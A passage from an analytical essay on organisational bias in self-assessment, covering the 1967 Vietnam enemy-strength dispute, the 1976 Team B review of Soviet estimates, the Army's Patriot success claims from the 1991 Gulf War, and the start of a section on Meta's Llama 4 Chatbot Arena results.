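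On 13 September Carver proposed a compromise to Westmoreland, and the next day everyone accepted it. The CIA statement of 1975 sets out the figures, here in thousands:

| Category | Washington draft, August | MACV | Agreed in Saigon | Published, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 121 | 119 | 119 | 118 |
| Support troops | 40–60 | 29 | 35–40 | 35–40 |
| Guerrillas | 60–100 | 65 | 70–90 | 70–90 |
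| Political cadres | 90 | 85 | 75–85 | 75–85 |
| Self-defence forces and Assault Youth | 120 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Total | 431–491 | 298 | 299–334 | 298–333 |

When the total is fixed in advance, adding people to one category means taking them from another or leaving a category out. MACV accepted more guerrillas and support troops than it had proposed, which is why the CIA later denied that its team had simply taken the military's numbers. But the midpoint of the range fell by 145,500 between the August draft and the published estimate, and removing one category accounts for 120,000 of that drop. The lower end of the published total is the same 298,000 that MACV had brought to the conference.

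The count of support troops shrank in smaller steps. In a memorandum of 9 November, CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), Adams listed the figures in successive drafts: 75,000 to 100,000, then 50,000 to 75,000, then 40,000 to 60,000, and finally "at least 35–40,000". A phrase saying that the number could be considerably higher lasted one draft before the drafters deleted it. Adams thought the evidence could support perhaps double the final figure. He wrote that "at least" made the sentence technically accurate but still misleading.

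### The table and the text

SNIE 14.3-67 came out on 13 November 1967. Its conclusions gave 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, a total of 208,000 at most. Ford describes this as substantially less than the Saigon agreement, but the 208,000 leaves out support troops. With them, the published military force was 223,000 to 248,000, only 1,000 below the agreed range. The comparison with the previous year's estimate of 285,000 to 305,000 troops was the damaging one. SNIE 14.3-67 explained that it used different categories, but to a reader who looked only at the two totals, the enemy would have seemed to have lost nearly 100,000 men.

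The text of the estimate did mention the people missing from its military figures. It acknowledged that the whole communist organisation was considerably larger than the military force, and that the self-defence forces might have numbered 150,000 in early 1966. The CIA argued in 1975 that these passages kept readers from focusing on the military figures alone. Ford thinks that caveats deep in the text carried less weight with readers than apparently firm numbers at the front, which is more plausible, given how busy the senior readers were. An earlier estimate, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, had also listed self-defence forces as part of the communist organisation and said that this one would give new figures for them.

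The forecast depended on the same reduced categories. CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), a version of the estimate dated 21 October, concluded that the enemy would need intensive recruitment and much more infiltration from the North than analysts had observed that year just to keep its regulars and guerrillas near their present strength. That conclusion is close to the crossover argument. According to the published estimate, there was a fairly good chance that enemy strength would continue to decline.

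On 11 November, two days before the estimate came out, MACV told the press that total enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. A CIA official who saw a draft of the announcement called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village". On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy "sees the strength of his forces steadily declining".

### Why the CIA gave way

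Most of the CIA's Vietnam analysts still thought MACV's count was far too low, and no CIA budget depended on the number of Viet Cong militia. But Helms needed the agencies to agree. He had told them in June to settle the matter, and he later said he had wanted the question "off the board" and did not care which figures they chose. Komer, Adams and Helms's biographer Thomas Powers say that Helms cabled Carver an order to reach agreement. Carver denied it, Helms could not remember giving one, and Ford found no such cable in the CIA's files. Carver already knew what Helms wanted, so he would hardly have needed an order.

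Helms was also in a much fiercer argument with the military and the White House over whether bombing North Vietnam was working. Powers thinks he gave in on the count because he did not want a second fight. This fits Pillar's observation that an intelligence service can sustain only so many bureaucratic fights. Carver's team was also divided. One member told Adams that the exact numbers made little difference, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's analyst took positions halfway between Carver's and MACV's. Westmoreland, Komer and the American ambassador, by contrast, all wanted a low total. MACV could hold out longer because they needed a particular number, while Helms needed only an agreed one.

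Helms chose not to send the president a split estimate with dissenting figures in footnotes, like those of the missile gap years. The CIA therefore endorsed a count that MACV's interest had lowered, and the two organisations now shared the same error. Anyone who later compared their official positions would not have seen that they had disagreed.

### The case for the lower count

MACV's narrower definition had some basis. A part-time hamlet guard was not equivalent to a soldier in a regular battalion, and a total that combines the two is a poor measure of how hard an army can fight. In its 1975 statement, the CIA said it had always accepted MACV's category as a reasonable measure of the combat threat, but had wanted the rest of the insurgency described and counted as well. The CIA's Saigon station pointed out that the Viet Cong could draw on 2.5 to 3 million people in the areas they controlled,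 many of whom did part-time work that uniformed troops did on the American side. On that view, any definition of "the enemy" is somewhat arbitrary.

The evidence was also weak. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, called it "spongy" and thought that insisting on the higher figure would have been intellectually dishonest. Captured documents put the number of guerrillas in early 1966 at 170,000 to 180,000, which the estimate's drafters considered almost certainly exaggerated. Adams accepted that some Viet Cong officials might inflate their returns to look good, but noted that others might understate them to avoid losing men to the regular army. His better argument was that, if the documents were right, the estimate's range of 70,000 to 90,000 meant the guerrillas had lost about half their number or more, while the population under Viet Cong control had shrunk by only 31%. He wanted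 the upper limit raised to at least 120,000.

Carver defended the compromise for the rest of his life. He argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet Offensive of early 1968 showed that it lacked the strength to do so, and that the agreed figures were therefore about right. But heavy losses during the offensive could also explain that failure.

These arguments could justify a narrower count if it were openly labelled as such, but they do not explain why the total had to stay below 300,000 whatever the evidence, or why Sharp wanted no mention of the category that MACV had removed. Moïse thinks it is a misunderstanding to see the dispute as really about definitions.

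### The Tet Offensive and the trial

On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacks across South Vietnam that reached 39 of its 44 provincial capitals. Two weeks later Carver wrote that the fighting in the cities had probably involved secret self-defence members and other groups "currently written out of the record" by MACV. He wanted to reconsider whether to exclude them.

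MACV's figures now contradicted each other. MACV estimated that 77,000 enemy troops had taken part in the offensive and that 38,600 had died in it and its aftermath. A CIA officer applied the usual ratio of 1.5 wounded for each man killed, which gives 96,500 casualties, more than the whole attacking force. In March, when a general repeated MACV's claims to a group of the president's senior advisers, the diplomat Arthur Goldberg asked him, "Who, then, are we fighting?" MACV had reasons to prefer both a low estimate of enemy strength and a high estimate of enemy losses, and the two preferences produced an impossible result.

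By May 1968 the CIA estimated enemy strength at 450,000 to 600,000, while the military still estimated 280,000 to 330,000. If the CIA was right, the old ceiling of 300,000 was a third to a half below the true figure. However, the CIA's range is an estimate from one side of the dispute, not a confirmed count.

Colonel Daniel Graham had defended MACV's total against Carver, but Allen said Graham told him that "of course" he had not believed it and that it was "the command position". Allen's account is second-hand, and Ford dates the remark to 1967 in one place and 1984 in another. Graham told Congress in 1975 that all the estimates, including MACV's, had been too high.

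In January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, a documentary based on Adams's charges, and Westmoreland sued the network, Adams and several CBS employees for libel. The defence collected sworn statements about pressure on figures other than the total. One MACV analyst said he was ordered in 1967 to lower his estimates of supply units. A CIA analyst said he had found that command pressure was forcing down the figures for Viet Cong recruitment, which would have made the crossover point look closer. In February 1985 Hawkins testified publicly for the defence, as did General Joseph McChristian, who had been Westmoreland's intelligence chief until mid-1967. Westmoreland dropped the suit that month before the jury reached a verdict, so no court ruled on whether the programme was true.

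Moïse thinks the programme did well at establishing that officers had deliberately distorted the estimates. He concedes that its makers broke with normal journalistic practice by giving little time to people who denied this, but concludes from evidence released since that the witnesses they featured most described events accurately. He faults CBS for suggesting that MACV had kept President Lyndon Johnson uninformed, because Johnson seems to have known much of what the official reports left out. The cables support him on this, since they show that Abrams and Komer worried about how the press would interpret a higher number, and a secret estimate had to match the public one in case somebody leaked it.

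## Team B, 1976: an outside panel chosen for its views

If an agency's interests or habits bias its estimates, one remedy is to have outsiders assess the same evidence. The American government tried this in 1976, under the name *competitive analysis*. A panel of outside experts known as Team B read the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and wrote a rival to the official National Intelligence Estimate. Team B concluded that the official estimates had understated the Soviet threat for more than a decade. It was right about much of the 1960s, but several of its own forecasts overstated the threat. The organisers had picked its members because they were already more pessimistic than the CIA.

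### Who asked for it

The request came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board thought the estimates were too low. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed a competitive analysis to President Gerald Ford. CIA director William Colby, backed by the heads of all the intelligence agencies, suggested that the board first examine an estimate his analysts were already writing. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

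The organisers set up three outside teams. Two dealt with technical questions and the third with Soviet objectives, meaning what Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for. "Team B" usually refers to the third team. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Another member was Daniel Graham, by then a retired general, who had defended the military's low count of enemy forces in Vietnam.

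Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states openly that the team's members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. A memorandum in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, describes the selection in much the same way. The assignment also favoured the more sombre view. The team had to determine whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied, but not whether there was a good case that they were less ambitious. If it found that Soviet aims could well be more ambitious, it had to explain where the estimates had gone wrong.

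### The underestimates of the 1960s

The board had good reason to want the official estimates challenged, because after the missile gap they had begun to be too low. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, puts the Soviet force at 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965. The 1964 estimate ruled out a Soviet attempt to match the United States in numbers. The Soviet Union then began a building programme that brought its force to 1,450 launchers by 1971, about seven times as many as before and the same number the US Air Force had predicted for 1966.

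Team B's report traces how slowly the official view changed. In the 1966 estimate, only the Air Force predicted, in a footnote, that Soviet leaders would refuse to remain inferior. By 1967 the number of Soviet launchers had tripled in two years, yet the estimators conceded only that the Soviet Union wanted to narrow the American lead. In 1968 they wrote that it would soon overtake the United States. The Air Force's interest had not changed since the missile gap, but an assessor who always leans towards high numbers will look perceptive whenever the true number is rising quickly.

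The strategist Albert Wohlstetter brought this record to public attention in 1974, in two articles for the journal *Foreign Policy*. He compared the forecasts that defense secretaries had given Congress with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. This contradicted a popular belief that American officials always exaggerated the threat. In February 1976, the CIA completed its own evaluation of its strategic estimates from 1966 to 1975.

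The agencies also had to correct an embarrassingly low estimate of Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and the agencies revised their figures for the previous decade accordingly. Team B took this as further proof that the agencies had underestimated the Soviet effort. But analysts counted missile silos from satellite photographs, and their count did not double with the budget estimate. One explanation is that the same weapons had cost twice as much as analysts thought because Soviet arms factories were less efficient than they had assumed.

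### The charge of mirror-imaging

Team B blamed most of the underestimates on *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they valued nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent. According to Team B, the CIA's analysts assumed that Soviet leaders thought the same way, would be satisfied with rough equality, and would then prefer to spend money on consumer goods.

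Team B argued that the analysts made this mistake because they relied on "hard" data from satellites and listening devices. A photograph can show how many silos a country has dug but not why it dug them. Analysts who do not study the enemy's purpose openly will fill the gap with assumptions drawn from their own society. Team B therefore gave more weight to "soft" evidence, such as Soviet history, speeches and military writing, much of which treated nuclear war as winnable. It also pointed to the Soviet Union's civil defence programme and its more than 700 hardened military facilities, which would make little sense if Soviet leaders thought nobody could survive a nuclear war.

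This was a fair criticism of how the CIA worked, but Team B's alternative was hard to test, because almost nothing a Soviet leader said or did could count as evidence of limited aims. Team B attributed Soviet caution to temporary weakness and saw détente, the easing of relations with the West, as a strategy for winning by other means. It took aggressive statements to Soviet audiences as sincere and reassuring statements to Westerners as attempts to influence them.

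Team B did some mirror-imaging of its own. It argued that a Soviet bomber of limited range could still be a strategic weapon, citing American plans to refuel the similarly limited FB-111 on its way to Soviet targets.

Team B's summary was more one-sided than the papers behind it. It claimed that the estimates had tended to play down the Soviet effort in every area the team examined. But one of the papers noted that in the 1960s the estimators had expected new medium-range missiles too soon and had predicted substantial numbers of one type, the SS-14, that never appeared.

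Team B suspected that policy had influenced the estimates as well. In 1967 the estimators had stressed that cost would limit Soviet missile defences. They said less about cost in 1968, and by 1971 had dropped the argument. Team B thought these changes followed the American debate over missile defence and arms control. It called this a strong circumstantial case, but accepted that it could not show anyone had ordered the changes. Such shifts can be good evidence of bias, but the estimators might also have revised their views because the arms talks were changing Soviet choices during the same years.

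### The submarine detector nobody had seen

The report's weakest argument concerns submarines. American missile submarines could survive a surprise attack because the Soviet Union could not find them in the open ocean. Every estimate from 1971 to 1975 predicted this would remain true, and the latest said the Soviet Union had "little potential" to succeed within ten years. Team B replied that Soviet researchers had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on detecting submarines without sound, for example by magnetism, radar or the disturbance they leave in the water. It added that Americans understood this work poorly.

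Nobody had observed such a system in use. Team B found its absence "difficult to understand" given the spending, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some and would deploy more. The more obvious explanation was that the research had not succeeded.

Some arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose analysts begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that the Soviet Union has a working system in service, and that they would have a 50% chance of noticing it. If they look and see nothing, the chance that it exists falls to 11%:

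$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{(0.2 \times 0.5) + (0.8 \times 1)} \approx 0.11$$

A lack of sightings can never raise the chance that the system exists. At most, if the system were perfectly hidden, the chance would stay at 20%. Heavy spending, however, was a legitimate reason to start with a higher figure.

Team B had a stronger case when it objected that the estimators had treated the chance of a Soviet breakthrough as almost zero. It also suspected them of wanting to protect the American submarine programme. But no evidence has since emerged of a Soviet system that could track American submarines across the open ocean, so the official forecast seems to have been right.

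### The other forecasts

In 1976 the Soviet Union had just over 20 Backfire bombers, and American analysts disagreed about whether it had built them to attack the United States or targets closer to the Soviet Union. According to the official estimates, the Soviet intercontinental bomber force would stay relatively small and the Backfire would be used mainly against Europe and China. Team B forecast "perhaps 500" Backfires by early 1984, which would have required about 65 new aircraft a year. Critics generally put the actual number by then at less than half of Team B's forecast.

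Team B also used its Backfire estimate as evidence of Soviet aims. It argued that so many Backfires, together with another new attack aircraft, would be more than the Soviet Union needed for nearby targets, which implied that some were meant for the United States. That argument is much weaker with half as many Backfires.

Team B also expected the SS-16, a mobile missile able to reach the United States, to "continue apace" and acquire multiple warheads. The official estimates had been that the programme would probably remain small, and that the Soviet Union would probably give up the mobile version if the two countries reached a second arms agreement. In that agreement, signed in 1979, the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and no large force appeared.

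The record on the economy is more mixed. Team B described Soviet output as large and expanding, and saw no prospect that civilian needs would restrain spending on strategic weapons. The official estimates had repeatedly predicted such restraint, which the build-up of the late 1960s and early 1970s seemed to contradict. In the late 1980s, however, Mikhail Gorbachev cut Soviet forces, partly to relieve a failing economy. Team B may have understood the leaders of 1976 better than the CIA did, but it treated their priorities as permanent features of the Soviet system.

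*Team B*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Garthoff's later verdict that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong. Garthoff was not a neutral judge either, because he had worked on American arms control negotiations, which Team B distrusted. His verdict seems fair for the main forecasts but too harsh for the team's account of the 1960s, which his own launcher figures support.

### Later reviews

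The Senate committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 but declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the two technical teams had made a constructive contribution, with real give and take. The debate over objectives had been less conclusive, partly because the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to argue with famous opponents. The committee also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees".

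In April 1989 the CIA evaluated its past forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces. Historians usually cite this review for its finding that estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise those forces. If so, the official forecasts were already too high when Team B complained that they were too low. It is hard to know how much Team B contributed to the later overestimates. Garthoff describes a renewed tendency in the late 1970s and early 1980s to infer aggressive intentions from growing Soviet forces, an inference Team B had encouraged.

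Team B's defenders have often stressed its influence, which does not show that its forecasts were accurate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1978 that its views had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, Pipes recalled the episode to help explain why American strategy had moved away from mutual assured destruction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, and argues that the faults it identified still affect American assessments.

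### Choosing the second assessor

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the composition of the team on objectives had "predetermined" its outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the official side already included the armed services, which often dissented.

Moynihan thought the selection was reasonable. He argued that the way to find out why estimates had been too low was to ask people who had considered them too low at the time, just as a review in 1962 might have recruited sceptics of the missile gap. That makes sense for explaining past errors but is a poor way to choose forecasters. Sceptics recruited in 1962 would probably have pushed the next forecasts down, just before the Soviet Union began its largest missile build-up.

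Suppose the true number is 100 and the official estimate is 90. An organiser who wants a higher answer recruits experts known for high estimates, and they report 130. The two estimates differ by 40, but the official error is only 10. Averaging them gives 110, which is no closer to the truth than the official estimate. The organiser could have predicted most of the gap from the choice of experts, so the gap is little evidence of bias at the agency.

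A second assessor can therefore remove the first one's bias only if it wasn't chosen to give the opposite answer. The same applies to outside checks on AI developers. Senator Malcolm Wallop preferred competing teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence. That could work if every side had an advocate and readers treated them all as advocates, but in 1976 only the more alarming view got its own outside team. The committee instead recommended groups with a broad range of views. On the submarine question, Team B similarly called for a new review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality as concerns the outcome".

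## The Patriot missile's success rate in the 1991 Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 80 Scud ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot many of them down with its Patriot missile. American leaders said at the time that Patriot almost never failed. Over the next 20 months the Army lowered its claimed success rate from 100% to about 60%, and congressional auditors found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of cases. The Army was assessing its own weapon, with help from Raytheon, which made it. Nobody has established how many Scud warheads Patriot destroyed, whereas satellites eventually made it possible to count the Soviet Union's missiles.

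### An anti-aircraft missile used against Scuds

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, reports in *Patriot Missile Software Problem* that the Army first wanted Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In the late 1980s the Army adapted the system to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. In *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO testimony to Congress, Davis (1992) describes the last of these upgrades, PAC-2, which had a faster fuse and a warhead that threw larger fragments.

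Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly further, which also made them faster. They travelled at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missiles that the Patriot upgrade was meant to stop. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage the modified Scuds, and the Army had only three PAC-2 missiles. Engineers rewrote the software in less than a week, and by the end of January 1991 about 600 PAC-2 missiles were in the Gulf. The modified Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, so Patriot's radar had to find the warhead among pieces of fuel tank and other debris.

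Both the Army and Raytheon gained from a high score. Hildreth (1992), in the Congressional Research Service report *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, notes that Patriot's reputation helped justify budget requests for improving it and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme to defend against long-range missiles. On 21 February 1991, defense secretary Dick Cheney told senators considering his budget that combat had proved Patriot's effectiveness. The coalition also wanted to reassure civilians under attack and keep Israel out of the war. But the Army also had a reason to want an accurate score, because it expected to rely on Patriot again and an inflated score could get its soldiers killed.

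### From 100% to 9%

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | General Norman Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 | Scuds engaged and "destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | President George Bush | 41 of 42 | Scuds engaged and "intercepted" |
| March 1991 | Army | 45 of 47 | Scuds fired at and "successfully intercepted" |
| December 1991 | Army | over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted |
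| April 1992 | Army, revised | over 70% in Saudi Arabia, over 40% in Israel | Engagements the Army judged successful |
| 1992 | Army, revised | 52% overall, 25% with high confidence | Warheads destroyed or disabled |
| September 1992 | GAO | about 9% | Engagements with strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead |

Bush gave his figure to workers at Raytheon's Patriot plant. He added that "not every intercept results in total destruction" (transcript, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), a qualification Schwarzkopf had not made two weeks earlier.

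The wartime figures covered only Scuds that Patriot had fired at. On 25 February, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery did not fire because its computer had miscalculated the Scud's position. The following month, the Army told Congress that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it had fired at. The two failures did not include the attack on the barracks, because Patriot had not fired at that Scud.

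### What counted as destroying a warhead

In its later assessments, the Army put each engagement into one of three categories. A *warhead kill* meant Patriot had made the Scud's warhead explode, burn or fail to go off. A *mission kill* meant Patriot had diverted the Scud and no significant damage had occurred in the defended area. *No kill* meant a powerful explosion on the ground had caused significant damage. The Army had no category for engagements with unknown outcomes. If a Patriot missed and the Scud fell harmlessly in the desert, the miss could easily look like a mission kill or a warhead kill.

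Counting diversions as successes made little difference to the Army's revised score. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, worked backwards from the Army's percentages and, assuming 46 engagements, calculated that only three of the claimed successes were diversions. The Army was claiming about 24 warhead kills, so most of the score depended on how it decided that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. It raised the score mainly by accepting weak evidence, unlike the American command in Vietnam, which had lowered its count by dropping a category.

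One of the two main sources for the Army's assessment was a draft report by its Ballistic Research Laboratory, which assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found warhead damage on the ground. As Davis told Congress, some units had not looked for any. A single engineer had spent 24 days examining sites in Saudi Arabia. He always arrived days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled the craters and removed the debris. His draft covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the Army cited it for all of them. One photograph, supposedly of a warhead that Patriot had disabled, showed a Scud fuel tank.

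Lewis and Postol say that fewer than one in four Scuds reportedly caused casualties or significant damage, mainly because the missiles were so inaccurate. If they are right about the cause, counting every harmless Scud as a success would have given a score of more than 75% to a Patriot battery that intercepted nothing.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended using ground damage to judge Patriot's success. He told Congress that a Scud warhead carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish almost any house, so the absence of such damage in a city was conclusive evidence that the warhead had not exploded. This is a good argument about cities, but many of the Scuds that the Army claimed as kills came down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas. The absence of damage also doesn't show that Patriot stopped a warhead from exploding,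 because some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds. On 19 January, before Patriot was operating in Israel, a Scud warhead hit a building in central Tel Aviv and ended up intact in a jewellery shop.

### The data the Army did not have

Patriot is designed to explode near its target, so an explosion does not show that the target was destroyed. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, a summary of the committee's 1992 investigation, explains that when Patriot's computer reported a "probable kill", this meant only that the missile had detonated near the target's calculated position. According to the Army, Patriot had to detonate within a few metres of a Scud to have a high chance of destroying the warhead. But the fuse could detonate the missile at up to six times that distance, where the chance was very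 low or zero, and the computer would still record a probable kill. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired in the war were used against debris or false targets.

The Army had few records that could have corrected these reports. It filmed none of the engagements, and crews used digital data recorders in only three of about 47. To print radar data on an engagement, an operator had to press a button at the right moment while under attack. Hildreth found such printouts for about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, and only one printout showed that a Patriot had detonated on its target.

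The Army often filled the gaps with data from its other main source, a spreadsheet that a training office had compiled from wartime telephone calls. In several cases, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. Some entries listed a warhead as destroyed when the call notes recorded only that Patriot had diverted the Scud. The officer responsible said he had never meant the spreadsheet to be used for analysing performance.

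The Army did not accept everything in its favour. The spreadsheet contained about 30% more warhead kills than the Army finally claimed, and Hildreth found one engagement that the Army scored as a failure even though its own evidence would have allowed it to claim a success. He still thought one could argue that the Army's system for resolving conflicts between sources, if it had one, was to favour those that suggested a kill. He found sufficiently credible evidence at every step for at least one claimed warhead kill, but not for the others.

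By April 1992 the Army had dropped the spreadsheet, gathered more records from individual units and cut its claims. It now had "high confidence" that Patriot had destroyed 25% of the warheads it engaged. Lewis and Postol, quoting GAO, note that the deputy project manager said this meant the scorers were more confident in those results than in their others, not that the Army was certain of them.

GAO then examined the high-confidence cases. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), published that September, found strong evidence for about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that a Scud slowed dramatically and debris appeared. For another 16% the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close to a Scud. GAO's summary once calls the 9% a share of Patriot "launches", but GAO must have meant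 engagements, because 9% and 16% add up to the Army's 25%. Of the 46 engagements, about four had strong evidence and about seven had weaker evidence.

### Postol's videotapes

Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used television footage of many of the engagements, which the Army had set aside. It often showed Patriots exploding far behind the Scuds. *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992) compares Patriot's warhead to a shotgun that fires about 1,000 pellets. Because the pellets spread out, a Patriot that misses by 30 metres is one-ninth as likely to damage the target as one that misses by 10 metres, and at several hundred metres the chance is practically zero.

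In footage from Saudi Arabia he counted about 25 clear misses and one hit, which might have been on a fuel tank rather than a warhead. He then asked how likely this would be if Patriot had really stopped 80% of Scuds. The Army had fired about three Patriots for each Scud it engaged. If $p$ is the chance that a single Patriot hits, and the shots are independent, then

$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.8 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.415$$

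The chance of seeing exactly one hit and 25 misses is therefore

$$26 \times 0.415 \times 0.585^{25} \approx \frac{1}{61{,}000}$$

If the true success rate were 40%, the odds against that result would be only about 17 to 1. The tapes were therefore much stronger evidence against the Army's claim of 80% than against a lower one. The calculation assumes that the clips were a fair sample of all the engagements and that the apparent misses were real.

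Peter Zimmerman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies disputed the second assumption, using charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared. A news camera records 30 frames a second, and he said a Scud could travel 35 metres between frames, so a direct hit would look like a late explosion behind the target. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) lists further objections from experts, who said that a single camera cannot measure depth, that the missiles were invisible against the night sky, and that broadcasters might have spliced together different engagements. The experts also challenged Postol's estimate that a Patriot's fireball looked more than 100 metres wide, because a daytime test photograph showed a burst of about 10 metres. GAO concluded that news video could not establish how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. But it had not done its own technical review of the tapes,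 and its interviewees included people from the Army's test range and from the industry that built Patriot.

The frame-rate objection holds for near misses but cannot explain most of Postol's cases, in which he estimated a gap of hundreds of metres. The lack of depth in single-camera footage is also a limited problem, because it can make a gap look smaller than it was but never larger, provided that the scale is right. It can therefore make a miss look like a hit, but not the reverse. In their 1993 study, Lewis and Postol used the Scud's own movement for scale rather than the fireball. In one engagement, the explosion was behind the Scud by the distance the Scud travelled in about nine frames, and the timing was uncertain by only about one frame.

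A later panel review, *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan et al., 1999), found that the Army's scores completely contradicted those based on the videos. The panel judged the technical objections to the video analysis "largely wanting" and thought the Army should have used the videos. Ignoring them is therefore hard to defend, but clouds and missing footage still leave the outcomes of many engagements uncertain.

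### False claims and unanswered questions

The claims of near-perfect interception were false if "intercepted" meant that Patriot had stopped the Scud, as most listeners would have assumed, and the Army's own revised figures contradict them. The later claims of 80% and 50% were unsupported, because no one could tell from the records how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. The 9% figure is the share of engagements for which strong evidence of success survived, so the true success rate could be higher. It could also be lower, since the House Committee on Government Operations had serious doubts even about those few cases. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the committee that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others. Those officers were judging only the engagements over Israel, and Israel was developing its own missile defence.

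The committee blamed the first false reports mainly on the confusion of war, the computer's misleading signals and the lack of systematic ground searches. It thought Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did not know their claims were wrong. An assessor with no stake in Patriot could have made such mistakes.

Organisational interest better explains what happened after the war, when the Army had time to check. A small team from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon assessed the missile's performance, and by April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. According to Pedatzur, both organisations had also taken part in an Israeli study during the war, which found that Patriot could not tell warheads from debris and that its fuse was ineffective at the high speeds involved. Project officials told GAO that they had spotted the weaknesses in their assessment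 themselves and had withheld it from Army headquarters. But they had already presented its figures to congressional staff.

Raytheon continued to defend the missile on broader grounds. Its manager Robert Stein argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* that the coalition had held together, Israel had stayed out of the war and few civilians had died. Postol agreed that Patriot had been a psychological and political success. That was a good reason to have deployed it, but it was not evidence of how many warheads it had destroyed.

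### An independent test office

In 1983 Congress had created an office for this kind of problem, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian who oversees tests of new weapons under realistic combat conditions. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, not to the service buying the weapon, and also sends reports to Congress. A major weapon generally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. The law also restricts how a manufacturer's employees can take part in operational tests of its weapon. But these rules apply to testing before full production, and the Patriot programme office scored the missile's performance in combat. Hildreth could not tell how critically the Defense Department had reviewed the result.

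Outside review changed the findings on other weapons from the same war. In GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the air campaign, auditors compared claims by manufacturers and the Defense Department with the available data. They found that many claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. But the test director, who works inside the Defense Department, may have less freedom to contradict it than GAO's auditors, who work for Congress.

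## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, 2025

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models that anyone can download, and advertised its high score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the answers they prefer. The score came from a version that Meta had not released, which ranked second. The released model ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it a few days later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena shortly before the launch. Eight of the paper's 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

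The Army had based its Patriot scores on poor records. Meta's Chatbot Arena score came from real votes and was roughly right for the model tested, but Meta chose which model to enter.

### How the Arena turns votes into ranks

A visitor to the Arena types a question and sees two answers, without the names of the models that wrote them. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The Arena converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the chance that it beats model $j$ at

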